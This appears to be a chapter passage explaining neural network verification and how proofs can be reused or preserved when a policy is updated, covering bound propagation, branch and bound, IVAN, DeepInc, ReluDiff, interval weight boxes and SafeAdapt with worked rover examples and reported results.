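A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In most networks that researchers verify, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron with a positive total is "on" and outputs the total, while one with a negative total is "off" and outputs 0.

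Suppose a rover's policy sets the motor power y from a slope reading x, which ranges from −1 (a steep descent) to 1 (a steep climb). It uses two neurons, a and b:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b.

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5. It holds because y always equals the absolute value of x, which is at most 1. A checker can't try every value of x, but it can calculate with ranges. If x is between −1 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2.

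This technique is called bound propagation. It takes little more time than running the network, and it is sound because the true output always lies inside the calculated range. But a range that goes up to 2 doesn't prove the property. The range is too wide because the calculation treats a and b as independent. They can't both be 1 at once, because a reaches 1 only on the steepest climb and b only on the steepest descent.

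Tighter methods keep track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. If the input z of a ReLU can be anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive, then its output satisfies three inequalities:

output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these limits form a triangle around the true values. In the rover example they give a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two upper limits always add up to 1, which proves the property. In a larger network, the triangles include many values that the neurons can't produce, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

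If the worst output that the bounds allow would violate the property, the checker runs the network on the corresponding input. If the actual output also violates the property, the checker has disproved it. Otherwise the bounds were too loose, and the checker needs a finer analysis.

### Branch and bound

The finer analysis starts with a neuron that could be either on or off. The checker splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and computes new bounds for each. The neuron's output equals its input in the first case and 0 in the second, so it no longer adds any looseness to the bounds.

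In the rover example, simple ranges are enough after one split. If the first neuron is on, x is at least 0, so b is 0 and y is at most 1. If it is off, a is 0 and y is again at most 1. The proof takes three bound computations, one that fails and two that succeed.

If the bounds on a case are still too loose, the checker splits it again on another neuron. The splits form a tree, with the whole problem at the root and the finished cases at the leaves. Once the checker has split on every neuron, the bounds are exact, so branch and bound is complete as well as sound, given unlimited time. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states, more than 10⁹⁰.

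In practice, a good choice of splits settles most cases long before that. Verifiers choose splits with a heuristic that estimates which neuron will tighten the bounds most, but these estimates are often poor. A check that reaches its time limit ends without a result, so a cautious agent has to reject the learning step, just as it would after a false alarm.

A checker can also split the range of an input, for example into gentle and steep slopes. This works well when the network has only a few inputs, but an image with thousands of pixels would need far too many splits.

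### What a training step leaves usable

A learning step in one of Gordon's plans left most of the product table unchanged, but a gradient update usually changes every weight. Suppose that after one such update the rover's policy is

a = ReLU(1.1x), b = ReLU(−0.9x + 0.05), y = 0.95a + 1.05b.

None of the old calculations applies any more, but the same split still works.

| Case | Upper bound on y before the update | Upper bound on y after the update |
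|---|---|---|
| No split | 2 | 2.04 |
| First neuron on | 1 | 1.10 |
| First neuron off | 1 | 1.00 |

The updated network has the same neurons in the same places, so the checker can again split on whether the first neuron is on or off. If it starts with these two cases, it computes two bounds instead of three. It computes both bounds anew and reuses only the choice of split from the old proof.

Older incremental solvers aren't much help here. A logic solver can keep what it has deduced when someone adds a constraint, but a training step changes all the constraints slightly. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, identify this as the main difference from earlier incremental solving. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, tried starting the commercial optimizer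 Gurobi from an earlier solution and found no significant speedup.

Engineers who fine-tune a network often freeze the early layers and train only the last one. The ranges that a checker calculated forwards through the frozen layers then remain valid, so it recomputes only what comes after them.

### How IVAN reuses the search tree

Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, the first general tool for incremental and complete verification of neural networks. It stores the tree of splits from the old network's proof, along with the bound at each node. Their example network has two inputs and four ReLUs, and the property to prove is that its output plus 14 is never negative. For the old network, the first lower bound on this sum was −7, which was too low to prove the property, and the full proof needed a tree of nine nodes. Verifying the updated network from scratch produces the same tree and takes nine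 bound computations.

The simplest way to use the old tree is to start from its leaves. The bounds at the four inner nodes were too loose to settle those cases last time and probably still are, so the checker skips them and computes bounds only for the five leaves. In the example, all five pass.

Skipping the inner nodes can't save more than about half the work. Each split adds one leaf, so a tree with n leaves has n − 1 inner nodes and 2n − 1 nodes in total. If all bounds take equally long and the tree stays the same, then

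speedup = (2n − 1)/n < 2.

A larger speedup requires a tree with fewer leaves. To find one, IVAN scores each split in the old proof by how much it raised the lower bound, using whichever of the two cases improved less. If a node's bound was −7 and its two cases reached −6 and −2, the split scores 1. IVAN removes splits that score no more than a threshold θ.

After removing a split, IVAN keeps the branch whose bound was closer to the original node's bound, since its splits probably suit that node best. It attaches this branch directly to the node and discards the other. In the small example, the first split had helped little. Removing it leaves three leaves, all of which pass, so the number of bound computations falls from nine to five and then to three.

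The old scores also guide any new splits. For each neuron, IVAN averages the scores of all the old splits on it and combines the average with the usual heuristic:

new score = α × heuristic estimate + (1 − α) × (average old score − θ).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the heuristic counts relative to past experience. In the example, restarting from the root with this new order takes five bound computations, as many as starting from the old leaves.

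### Why an outdated tree can't give a false proof

IVAN is sound even if the old and new networks behave completely differently. Every neuron is either on or off for any input, so the leaves of the tree together cover all inputs, whatever the weights are. IVAN uses the new weights to compute a bound at each leaf, and splits further wherever the bound is too loose. It reports that the property holds only after proving it at every leaf.

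When IVAN removes a split, the branch it keeps still covers both possibilities, because it no longer assumes that the neuron is on or off. If the split was necessary, some leaf will fail and IVAN will split again. No path through the tree splits on the same neuron twice, so the search must eventually end. A badly outdated tree can only waste time, like the outdated precisions that Beyer and colleagues reuse for software.

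IVAN's proof for the new network doesn't depend on the earlier result, whereas Gordon's re-checks assume that the property held before the learning step. IVAN can even start from the tree of a failed check. An agent can also re-check after a batch of a thousand training steps, because the method compares only the starting and final networks.

A tree that splits inputs instead of neurons doesn't refer to anything inside the network, so its leaves would still cover every case for a network with different hidden layers, as long as the inputs were the same.

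### IVAN's results

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers, two for handwritten digits and three for small photographs. Each property required the classifier to give the same answer when every pixel changed by up to a small amount. They made the updated networks by rounding the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. The table shows the total time for the standard check divided by that for the incremental one.

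| Classifier | Neurons | IVAN, 16-bit | IVAN, 8-bit | Old leaves only, 16-bit | Old leaves only, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 2.51 | 1.07 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Photos, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Photos, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 0.75 |
| Photos, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.15 |

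The reported average speedup is 2.4, although the ten IVAN figures in the table have a geometric mean of about 2.2. The average is about 2.9 for 16-bit rounding and 1.6 for 8-bit rounding. 8-bit steps are about 256 times as large as 16-bit steps over the same range of weights, so the old tree fits the rounded network less well.

Starting from the leaves of the old search tree without pruning or reordering gave almost no speedup after 8-bit rounding, and slowed the check of one network. Reordering alone did better than this in nine of the ten tests. This suggests that much of IVAN's speedup comes from learning which splits are useful, and less from skipping old work. The gain would therefore be smaller over a standard verifier that already chose its splits well.

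The averages also depend on a small number of hard cases. Ugare and colleagues call a case hard if its old tree had more than five nodes, and only 64 of the 660 cases that the standard check solved were hard. On the other 596, IVAN took about as long as the standard check, and it was slightly slower on some because storing and processing the tree takes time.

The largest speedup was 43-fold, on one digit property. IVAN cut the old tree from 345 nodes to 28, of which only the 14 leaves needed new bounds, and verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. That property took about 40% of the standard check's total time on its network. Without it, the overall speedup on that network would drop from 4.4 to about 2.7.

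The speedup also depended on how θ was tuned. Setting θ to 0, which stops IVAN from penalizing splits that helped only a little, gave the same network a speedup of only about 2.5.

IVAN also finished 13 checks that the standard verifier couldn't complete within the time limit, and never timed out on a case that the standard verifier solved. Each extra result could let an agent keep a useful learning step that it would otherwise have to reject.

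The tests closest to a control policy used ACAS-XU, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The properties checked cover large regions of possible encounters, and the checker split the inputs instead of the neurons. The reported average speedup was 3.8x. The speedup in overall time was 9.5x after 16-bit rounding and 3.1x after 8-bit rounding. On the hard 16-bit cases, the total time fell from 305 seconds to 32.

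### Rounded weights and learned weights

None of these main tests used a network that had just taken a learning step. Rounding moves each weight to the nearest allowed value regardless of what the network does, so many of the small errors should cancel out. A gradient update changes the weights together to alter particular outputs, so it could have a much larger effect on the bounds for the same total change in the weights.

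But a single gradient update may change the weights far less than 8-bit rounding does. The speedup after real learning could be higher or lower than the published figures, and we can't tell which from the rounding tests. Ugare and colleagues ran one stress test with larger random changes to the weights, and IVAN was sometimes slower than a fresh check.

The tests also applied only one change to each original network, whereas checking an agent as it learns would mean reusing the tree many times. If the checker always started from the old leaves and never pruned, the tree could never shrink. Pruning counteracts growth, but a test of one update doesn't show whether it does so enough over hundreds of updates. A more informative experiment would save a policy at regular intervals during training and check the same properties on each version, starting from the previous version's tree.

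IVAN's speedups also depend on the baseline. On the image classifiers, the baseline verifier solved a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, at every node. Ugare and colleagues didn't time IVAN against newer verifiers such as Beta-CROWN, which use faster bound propagation. In principle, IVAN's method can work with any branch-and-bound verifier, but the speedup may differ.

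With a threefold speedup, a check that took a minute still takes 20 seconds, which is far longer than a typical gradient update of a small policy. It would usually make sense to train for a while before checking, rather than check after every update.

### Re-testing the old contradictions

At about the same time, Yang and colleagues developed DeepInc, which keeps more of the old proof. It extends Marabou, a verifier that assumes the network violates the property and looks for a contradiction in every case. DeepInc records which equation produced the contradiction at each leaf, then tests whether the corresponding equation for the updated network still produces a contradiction.

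One of their example networks has two inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

y = 0.4a + 0.6b,

where a and b are the outputs of two ReLUs. A violation means that y is at least 0.3. Consider the leaf where the first neuron is on and the second is off, so b is 0. Simple bound propagation gives a ≤ 0.8 and therefore y ≤ 0.32, which isn't a contradiction. But the second neuron is off only for some inputs, and for those a is at most 0.4. This gives y ≤ 0.16, which rules out a violation.

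Suppose training raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 and the largest possible value of a to 0.45. The same equation gives y ≤ 0.225, so the contradiction still holds. To make this test succeed as often as possible, DeepInc uses linear programming to tighten the ranges of the variables in that equation. If there is still no contradiction, it resumes the ordinary search from that leaf. Like IVAN, DeepInc is sound and complete for the new network.

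If the old network violated the property, DeepInc first looks for a new violation in the leaf where it found the old one. It then searches the unexplored leaves, starting with the nearest, and leaves the cases it had proved safe until last. In one version of the example with slightly altered weights, it found a new violation in the old leaf after a single adjustment.

Yang and colleagues report that DeepInc was faster than a fresh check in most cases with small changes. When the property held both before and after the change, DeepInc was sometimes faster by several orders of magnitude. When DeepInc was slower, they found signs that the change, although small, had substantially altered the network's behaviour.

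They also used DeepInc to check repaired networks. Their repair method adjusts the weights to fix a violated property, and limits the size of the changes so that other properties are likely to still hold. This is closer to a learning step than rounding is, because it changes the weights in order to change the network's behavior.

### Finding unsafe updates sooner

A proof has to cover every leaf, but a checker can reject an update as soon as it finds one violation. The order in which it visits the leaves therefore matters most when the update is unsafe. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use the old tree to decide where to look first.

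The paper's tool, Olive, ranks the nodes of the old tree by two signs that a violation is likely. The first is how far the old bound was from proving the property. The second is depth, because deeper nodes involve less approximation, so an apparent violation there is more likely to be real. One version of Olive always follows this ranking, while the other also tries less promising nodes in case the new network differs too much from the old one for the ranking to be reliable.

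Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 altered versions of five image classifiers. It was clearly faster than IVAN on problems with a violation and about as fast on the rest. This could help a learner that proposes many updates and discards most of them. But these networks, too, were made by rounding weights or pruning (removing) some of them, so the results provide little evidence about updates that a learner would make.

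*Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, a research project at POSTECH in South Korea, is based on the view that current methods still leave much of the information from earlier searches unused.

### Facts that hold for one network only

Some incremental methods reuse proved facts instead of splits, but the facts hold only while the network stays the same. Elsaleh and colleagues record "conflicts", which are combinations of on and off neurons that can't lead to a violation. For example, if a checker finds that no violation is possible with neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, it can rule out that combination immediately when it later checks a smaller region of inputs.

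The checker can soundly reuse conflicts when the region shrinks, because shrinking it can't create a new violation. A training step can create one, so the checker would have to prove each conflict again before using it on the updated network. Splits need no new proof because they only divide the problem into cases, without assuming any result for them.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested their method on three tasks:

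- Finding how much a digit image can change before the classifier's answer changes: the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. Within the time limit, the method solved 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160.
- Proving properties by repeatedly dividing the input region: the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.
- Finding a small set of pixels that is enough to determine a classifier's answer: the sets were only slightly smaller on average, 844 pixels instead of 849, but the method tended to reach small sets sooner.

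In the second task, a learned controller steers a spacecraft towards a dock, and a second network serves as a certificate that it will arrive safely. Training alternates with verification, and any fault the verifier finds in the certificate becomes a new training example. The verifier reused conflicts only within a single check, from a region of inputs to its subregions, and not between rounds of training. The speedup of 1.92 therefore isn't a speedup for re-checking after learning.

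An agent could still use conflicts within each re-check, especially if it has to verify many overlapping input regions. After the next update, it would have to start collecting them again.

### Proof templates

Another method saves a proof about the later layers of a network and shares it among many inputs. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is worthwhile. A proof template is a set of ranges, one for each neuron in some middle layer, with a proof that any values within them lead to an acceptable output. To check a new region of inputs, the verifier propagates bounds up to that layer. If the resulting ranges fit inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

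Let L be the number of layers, k the layer with the template, and ρ the fraction of checks that fit. Let c be the extra time per check for making and comparing templates, as a fraction of an ordinary check. If all layers take equally long, then

speedup = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

A template after the third of seven layers speeds up verification by a factor of about 1.4 if 60% of the checks match and the extra time is 5%. If only 5% of the checks match, the factor falls to about 0.98, so the template makes verification slower.

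Matches can be rare because a template must be wide enough to contain the ranges from many different checks, yet precise enough to support a proof. Every neuron whose range includes both positive and negative values makes the later bounds looser. If different inputs leave the signs of different neurons uncertain, a template that covers them all may be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that templates generally matched more often in networks trained to be provably robust than in ordinary ones.

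FastCert's developers tested an existing policy that always placed one template after each of two fixed layers. It made some checks up to 1.91 times as fast as verification without templates, but made verification 1% to 14% slower where matches were rare. Their tool, FastCert, first tries templates on 200 sample checks, then decides which layers to use or whether to do without templates. It was faster than the fixed policy in 46 of 48 tests, by an average factor of 1.13. Where templates couldn't help, the average slowdown fell from 10.1% to 1.6%.

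Each of these comparisons involved one unchanged network and up to 75,000 checks around a single image. FastCert's sampling is worthwhile there because it takes little time compared with so many checks. An agent that needs only a few properties verified after each update would benefit much less.

A template's proof concerns only the layers after the template, so it remains valid if training changes only the earlier layers. Fine-tuning, however, usually changes the later ones. Das and colleagues describe a method from 2022 that adapts templates to approximate versions of a network, such as rounded ones. A verifier could also try to prove each old template again with the new weights, which takes one pass through the later layers. If the template still holds, it can again shorten every check that fits inside it.

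## Keeping neural updates inside a region already proved safe

The methods in the previous section all speed up verification of the updated network, but they still have to repeat it. An agent can avoid most of that work if engineers prove the property once for a whole range of weights and learning stays inside that range. Any update within the range is then known to be safe before the agent makes it, as with deleting an edge from one of Gordon's plans. It is hard to find a range wide enough for the agent to learn something useful.

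### The margin argument

Suppose the old network's proof shows that its output always stays at least a margin m away from any value that would violate the property. If the new network's output differs from the old one's by less than m on every relevant input, the new network also satisfies the property.

The rover policy from the previous section sets motor power y from a slope reading x, and y must never exceed 1.5. The proof showed that y is at most 1, so the margin is 0.5. If the two networks differ by less than 0.5 everywhere, then for any x

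new y = old y + (new y − old y) < 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Many policies instead score each available action and take the one with the highest score. The margin is then the best safe action's score minus the best unsafe action's score. If the margin is at least m and every score changes by less than m/2, the policy still chooses a safe action.

The checker has to compare each new network with the one whose proof supplied the margin, because small changes can add up over many updates, as they can with stored probabilities.

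### Bounding the difference between two networks

Subtracting the two networks' output ranges gives a very loose bound on how much their outputs differ, because it ignores that both networks receive the same x. The unsplit ranges for the rover's policy go up to 2 before the update and 2.04 after it, so subtracting them allows a difference of up to 2.04, although the two policies never differ by more than about 0.05.

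*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced a method that goes through both networks together, bounds the difference between each pair of matching neurons, and carries these bounds forward to the output. This works well because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. If two inputs are 0.1 apart, their outputs are at most 0.1 apart.

The rover's update changed a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b into a′ = ReLU(1.1x), b′ = ReLU(−0.9x + 0.05), y′ = 0.95a′ + 1.05b′. The first neuron's input changes by 0.1x, so its output changes by at most 0.1 in either direction. The second neuron's input changes by 0.1x + 0.05, so its output changes by between −0.05 and 0.15. The difference in motor power is

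y′ − y = 0.95(a′ − a) + 1.05(b′ − b) − 0.05a + 0.05b,

which lies between about −0.20 and 0.30. An increase of 0.30 is within the margin of 0.5, so the update passes without any case splits. The old proof needed a split to establish the margin, and the new check gets the benefit of it.

When the bounds are too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region, as in branch and bound. Paulsen and colleagues also tested existing verifiers on a simple task: proving that a network gives the same output as an exact copy of itself. One verifier ran out of time after several hours and another could never have succeeded, while ReluDiff finished in less than a second. ReluDiff also proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and activity recognition, while no other tool proved more than 413.

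In a small example from *NeuroDiff* (2020), a successor to ReluDiff, bounding the two networks separately puts their difference between −21.83 and 21.12, and ReluDiff narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56. Much of the remaining looseness arises because ReluDiff often replaces formulas in terms of the inputs with plain numbers, which loses track of how the neurons depend on each other.

A safe update can fail the comparison. If the rover learns to use much less power, the difference may be far larger than 0.5 even though y is further from its limit than before. When y has a limit on only one side, the checker should therefore bound only changes towards that limit.

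### How far the last layer can move

Ugare and colleagues proved a theorem about a related question: how far can the weights move before the old proof's case splits stop being enough? It applies when training changes only the weights of the last layer. The old splits give the same result on the new network as long as

size of the change ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η).

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. LB is the lowest bound, over all the cases, on a quantity that must not be negative, which for the rover is 1.5 − y. C lists the outputs' coefficients in that quantity, and ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. η is the greatest possible length of the last layer's input vector.

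With the rover's single split, LB is 0.5 and ‖C‖ is 1. One neuron is off in each case and the other is at most 1, so η is 1. The limit is therefore 0.5. Both output weights start at 1, so one can rise to 1.5 if the other doesn't change, or both can rise to 1.35.

The theorem also applies to splits that failed. Without any split, the rover's bound on 1.5 − y is −0.5, and both neurons might be 1, so η is √2. The limit is about 0.35, and for any smaller change the unsplit check will fail again. The network was already safe, so here |LB| measures how far the bounds were from a proof, not a safety margin. Even when the proof succeeds, loose bounds can make |LB| much smaller than the true margin.

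Ugare and colleagues use the theorem to identify updates for which starting from the old leaves gives the best possible result. IVAN still computes a new bound for every leaf. An agent that trains only its last-layer weights could skip computing these bounds, because the theorem guarantees they will pass.

The limit is much tighter for larger networks. Suppose the last layer receives 100 values between 0 and 1, so η can be 10, and the property compares two scores, so ‖C‖ is √2. If LB is 0.5, the limit is about 0.035. If the change is spread evenly over the 200 weights that produce the two scores, each weight can move by only 0.0025.

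### Fitting the new layers into the old ranges

A proof by bound propagation stores a range for every neuron. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) lists conditions under which these ranges also prove the property for an updated network. The main condition is that each new layer maps every value in the previous layer's old ranges to a value in its own old ranges, and the last layer maps them to acceptable outputs. If this holds, no input can lead to an unacceptable output, because the neurons' values stay within the old ranges until the last layer.

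Each layer's test is a small problem, and a computer can run all of them at once. The tests can pass because the old ranges were usually wider than necessary. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the input region grows slightly while the network stays the same. A neuron's stored range was 0 to 12, and recalculating it with the same simple method gives 0 to 12.4, which goes beyond the stored range. An exact calculation shows that the neuron can't exceed 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

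If one layer fails, the checker can compute a wider range for it and continue until a later layer fits inside its old range. This resembles Gordon's search, which stops when it reaches marked states. If no later layer fits, the checker has to examine the extra values in more detail, and in the worst case it has to verify the whole network again. The checker can also test two or three layers together, which is slower but less likely to fail because it can ignore the old ranges between them.

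Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane using a camera. They froze the image-processing layers and verified only the layers after them, because verifiers couldn't handle the whole network. They then fine-tuned the network four successive times. Checking the updated networks took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original verification time. The first update saved the least because its original verification was already fast.

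These times assume parallel computing. Cheng and Yan divided the network into two parts and counted only the time for the slower one, so on a single processor the speedups could shrink by as much as half. All the updates also passed, so the experiment doesn't show how long a failed test and its repair would take.

### Giving every weight an interval

Cheng and Yan's tests still have to run after every update. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, replace each weight with an interval and propagate bounds through the resulting "interval network". If the property holds for the interval network, it holds for every ordinary network whose weights lie within the intervals. After a learning step, the checker only has to confirm that each weight is still within its interval.

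For the rover, suppose every weight and both hidden neurons' constants may move by up to 0.1 from their original values. For slopes between 0 and 1, the first neuron is at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, and the second is at most 0.1. The output weights are at most 1.1, so

y ≤ 1.1 × (1.2 + 0.1) = 1.43.

The same bound holds for slopes between −1 and 0, so every policy in the box is safe. The updated policy is in the box because none of its parameters changed by more than 0.1.

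When the weights leave the box, Wei and Liu build a new one around the current weights. They keep the previous division of the input region, which saves time for the same reason as reusing IVAN's tree. They tested both ideas on an image classifier and on a network that predicts a person's movements, which received a real training update at each of 100 time steps. The table gives average times per step.

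| Network and what training changed | Fresh check | Old division re-used | Interval network added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement prediction, all layers | 11.55 s | 3.90 s | 0.43 s |
| Movement prediction, last layer only | 11.40 s | 3.94 s | 0.38 s |
| Image classifier | 74.8 s | 24.3 s | 7.8 s |

The speedup for movement prediction was about 27 when all the layers changed. When only the last layer changed, storing the results for the frozen layers cut the time to 0.12 seconds, a speedup of 94. These results are more relevant to learning than the tests with rounded weights, because gradient updates produced the changes.

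However, these checks left part of the input region unproved. In the first row of the table, even the fresh check covered only 93.7% of sampled inputs, and the interval network covered 93.1%. The speedup therefore means reaching nearly the same incomplete result sooner. An agent that needs a guarantee for every input would have to spend more time checking the remaining inputs or reject the update.

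Wei and Liu made each interval five times as wide as the largest weight change in a single step. Wider intervals would last longer but leave more inputs unproved. If a step inside the box takes almost no time, the 0.43-second average corresponds to a new box about every nine steps.

They also suggest building the next box in the background while the agent still uses the current one. This works only if a box lasts longer than it takes to build. Suppose the weights take at least five steps to leave a box, and building one takes three steps. When the new box is ready, the weights may have used three of its five steps, so the checker has to start a new box every two steps. If building took six steps, the weights could leave the new box before its proof was finished.

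### Searching for a larger box

Some weights affect the output far more than others, so giving them all similar intervals makes the safe region smaller than it needs to be. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead search for the largest box they can prove safe. They call any connected safe region around the current weights a "locally invariant domain", even one that contains only the current weights and so allows no learning.

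The search alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the sides of the box to enlarge it, with a penalty if the computed bound breaks the property. The second raises or lowers that penalty, depending on how badly the bound breaks the property or how much room remains. Bounding a network's output over the whole box takes at most four times as long as running the network once. The search can end slightly outside the safe region, so a final calculation must certify the box before use.

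Training can then use any algorithm and any data. After each update, a simple program clips the weights by moving every weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint. If a model must preserve its performance on several earlier tasks, its weights have to stay inside the boxes for all of them.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly preserve average accuracy on an earlier task, which they can only estimate from a sample. With 1,000 test examples, they must allow for an error of about 4.8 percentage points to be 99% confident of the true accuracy. A safety rule that must hold in every state needs a different kind of test.

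### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this method to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agent has already learned one task safely, the source task, and must now learn a second. The aim is to guarantee that it would still behave safely on the source task at every point during the new training. The procedure has four steps.

1. Engineers label each combination of state and action as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if there is any chance that the next state will be one to avoid, such as a hole in the ice. The labels can come from a simple rule, like "next to a hole, don't move towards it", and don't require exact probabilities.
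2. A program lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions. This is the safe data set. It includes states that the current policy never visits, because the updated policy might visit them.
3. The search finds a large box around the current weights in which the policy prefers a safe action in every listed state.
4. The agent trains on the second task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. After every update, the program clips the weights to the box. If a weight started at 0.50 and may move by 0.03, an update to 0.56 becomes 0.53.

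The third step needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the weights. "Is the top action safe?" can flip from yes to no at once, so it gives the search no direction in which to improve. The search instead turns the scores into probabilities and adds up those of the safe actions. If a state has k safe actions, it requires

total probability of safe actions > k / (k + 1).

If a state has k safe actions and their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), the most probable action is safe. At least one safe action must have a probability above 1/(k + 1), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 75%. In practice, the search applies the strictest threshold to all the states.

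The requirement is sound but not complete. If one safe action has a probability of 25% and four unsafe actions have 18.75% each, the agent picks the safe one, but the total probability of safe actions is below the 50% threshold. The search would therefore exclude some safe weights.

The search uses interval bounds on the scores to find the worst case in the box. It maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the interval widths, which is equivalent to maximizing the box's volume. This objective also penalizes boxes that leave any weight almost no room to change, because the logarithm of a width near zero is a large negative number.

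### Results on two grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes, which are in different places in the second task. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the apples move between tasks.

The experiments compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered in the first task. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The results below are averages over ten runs. A "critical state" is one with at least one unsafe action.

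| World and training method | Critical states handled safely, first task | Safe episodes, first task | Reward, first task | Reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4, before new training | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
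| Poisoned Apple 5×5, before new training | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, ordinary PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The clearest benefit is in Frozen Lake. Ordinary PPO learned the second task perfectly, but 90% of its episodes on the first task were then unsafe. SafeAdapt learned the second task equally well and stayed safe on the first. Part of the reason may be that the agent's input includes the task number. If that input is 0 in the first task, the weights attached to it can't affect first-task behaviour, so the box can allow them to vary widely.

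In Poisoned Apple, every episode was safe with every method. SafeAdapt's advantage was in states the agents didn't reach. Its reward on the first task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary PPO. The agent still avoided the poison, but it had forgotten how to collect all the good apples.

Another test used lakes of three sizes. On the largest, an 8×8 grid, ordinary PPO acted safely in 49% of the critical states, EWC in 79%, and SafeAdapt in all of them. But SafeAdapt completed the second task in only 88% of runs, while the other two methods always completed it. Anisimov and colleagues used the same network for every size, and a larger one might have done better. They also list only one penalty strength for EWC, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more of its safe behaviour.

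### What the guarantee covers

SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the source task. On the second lake, the agent has to learn from rewards where the holes are, and nothing prevents it from falling in. To extend the guarantee to the second task, engineers would need labels for it and a box inside which the agent is safe on both tasks.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. PPO usually explores by sampling actions according to their probabilities, and a total probability of just over 75% for the safe actions leaves almost 25% for unsafe ones. The policy is therefore safe at every stage of training only if it is deployed without this sampling.

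The safe data set has to include every critical state, so the number of states must be finite. For a continuous input such as the slope, the search would have to prove safety over whole regions, as Wei and Liu do, and that would narrow the range in which the weights can change.

Each label covers only the agent's next step. That is enough if every state the agent can reach has a safe action, because the agent can then always take another safe step. SafeAdapt assumes that there are no critical states without a safe action. This assumption fails if a step labelled safe leads onto a slope where the rover can only slide into a hole. Engineers could label that step unsafe, but they would have to work backwards from every such trap. Because any chance of harm makes an action unsafe, the method also can't handle a rover whose every action carries a small risk of a crash. That case needs a limit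 on the total probability of a crash, as in the certificates for Markov chains.

Finally, the guarantee doesn't require the agent to reach its goal. The box may not even contain a policy that does.

With complete labels, there are simpler ways to get the same protection. The agent could consult the labels before every move and block unsafe actions. Anisimov and colleagues object that this can hide that the policy has forgotten how to act safely, and that it requires a filter that is always running. A checker could also run the updated network on every listed state. On a 4×4 lake, this would take at most 16 runs and be almost instant, and it would accept safe policies outside the box. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn inside a box, but not that the box saves time.

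### How much learning the box forbids

A box of safe weights has to shrink as the network gets deeper. Take a chain of layers with one neuron each, where every weight is 1, the input is at most 1 and the output must not exceed 1.5. If each of the L weights can rise by r, the output can reach (1 + r)ᴸ. Each weight can therefore rise by about 0.22 with two layers, but by only 0.04 with ten. Real networks leave even less room, because interval bounds also get looser with depth and width.

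Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that keeping updates inside the proved region can effectively freeze the early layers of a deep network, because small changes there widen the ranges in every later layer. In their tests with an 18-layer image classifier and with large language models, they trained only a final linear layer on new tasks. This is a useful way to adapt a large model, but the tests don't show that the method can certify changes throughout one.

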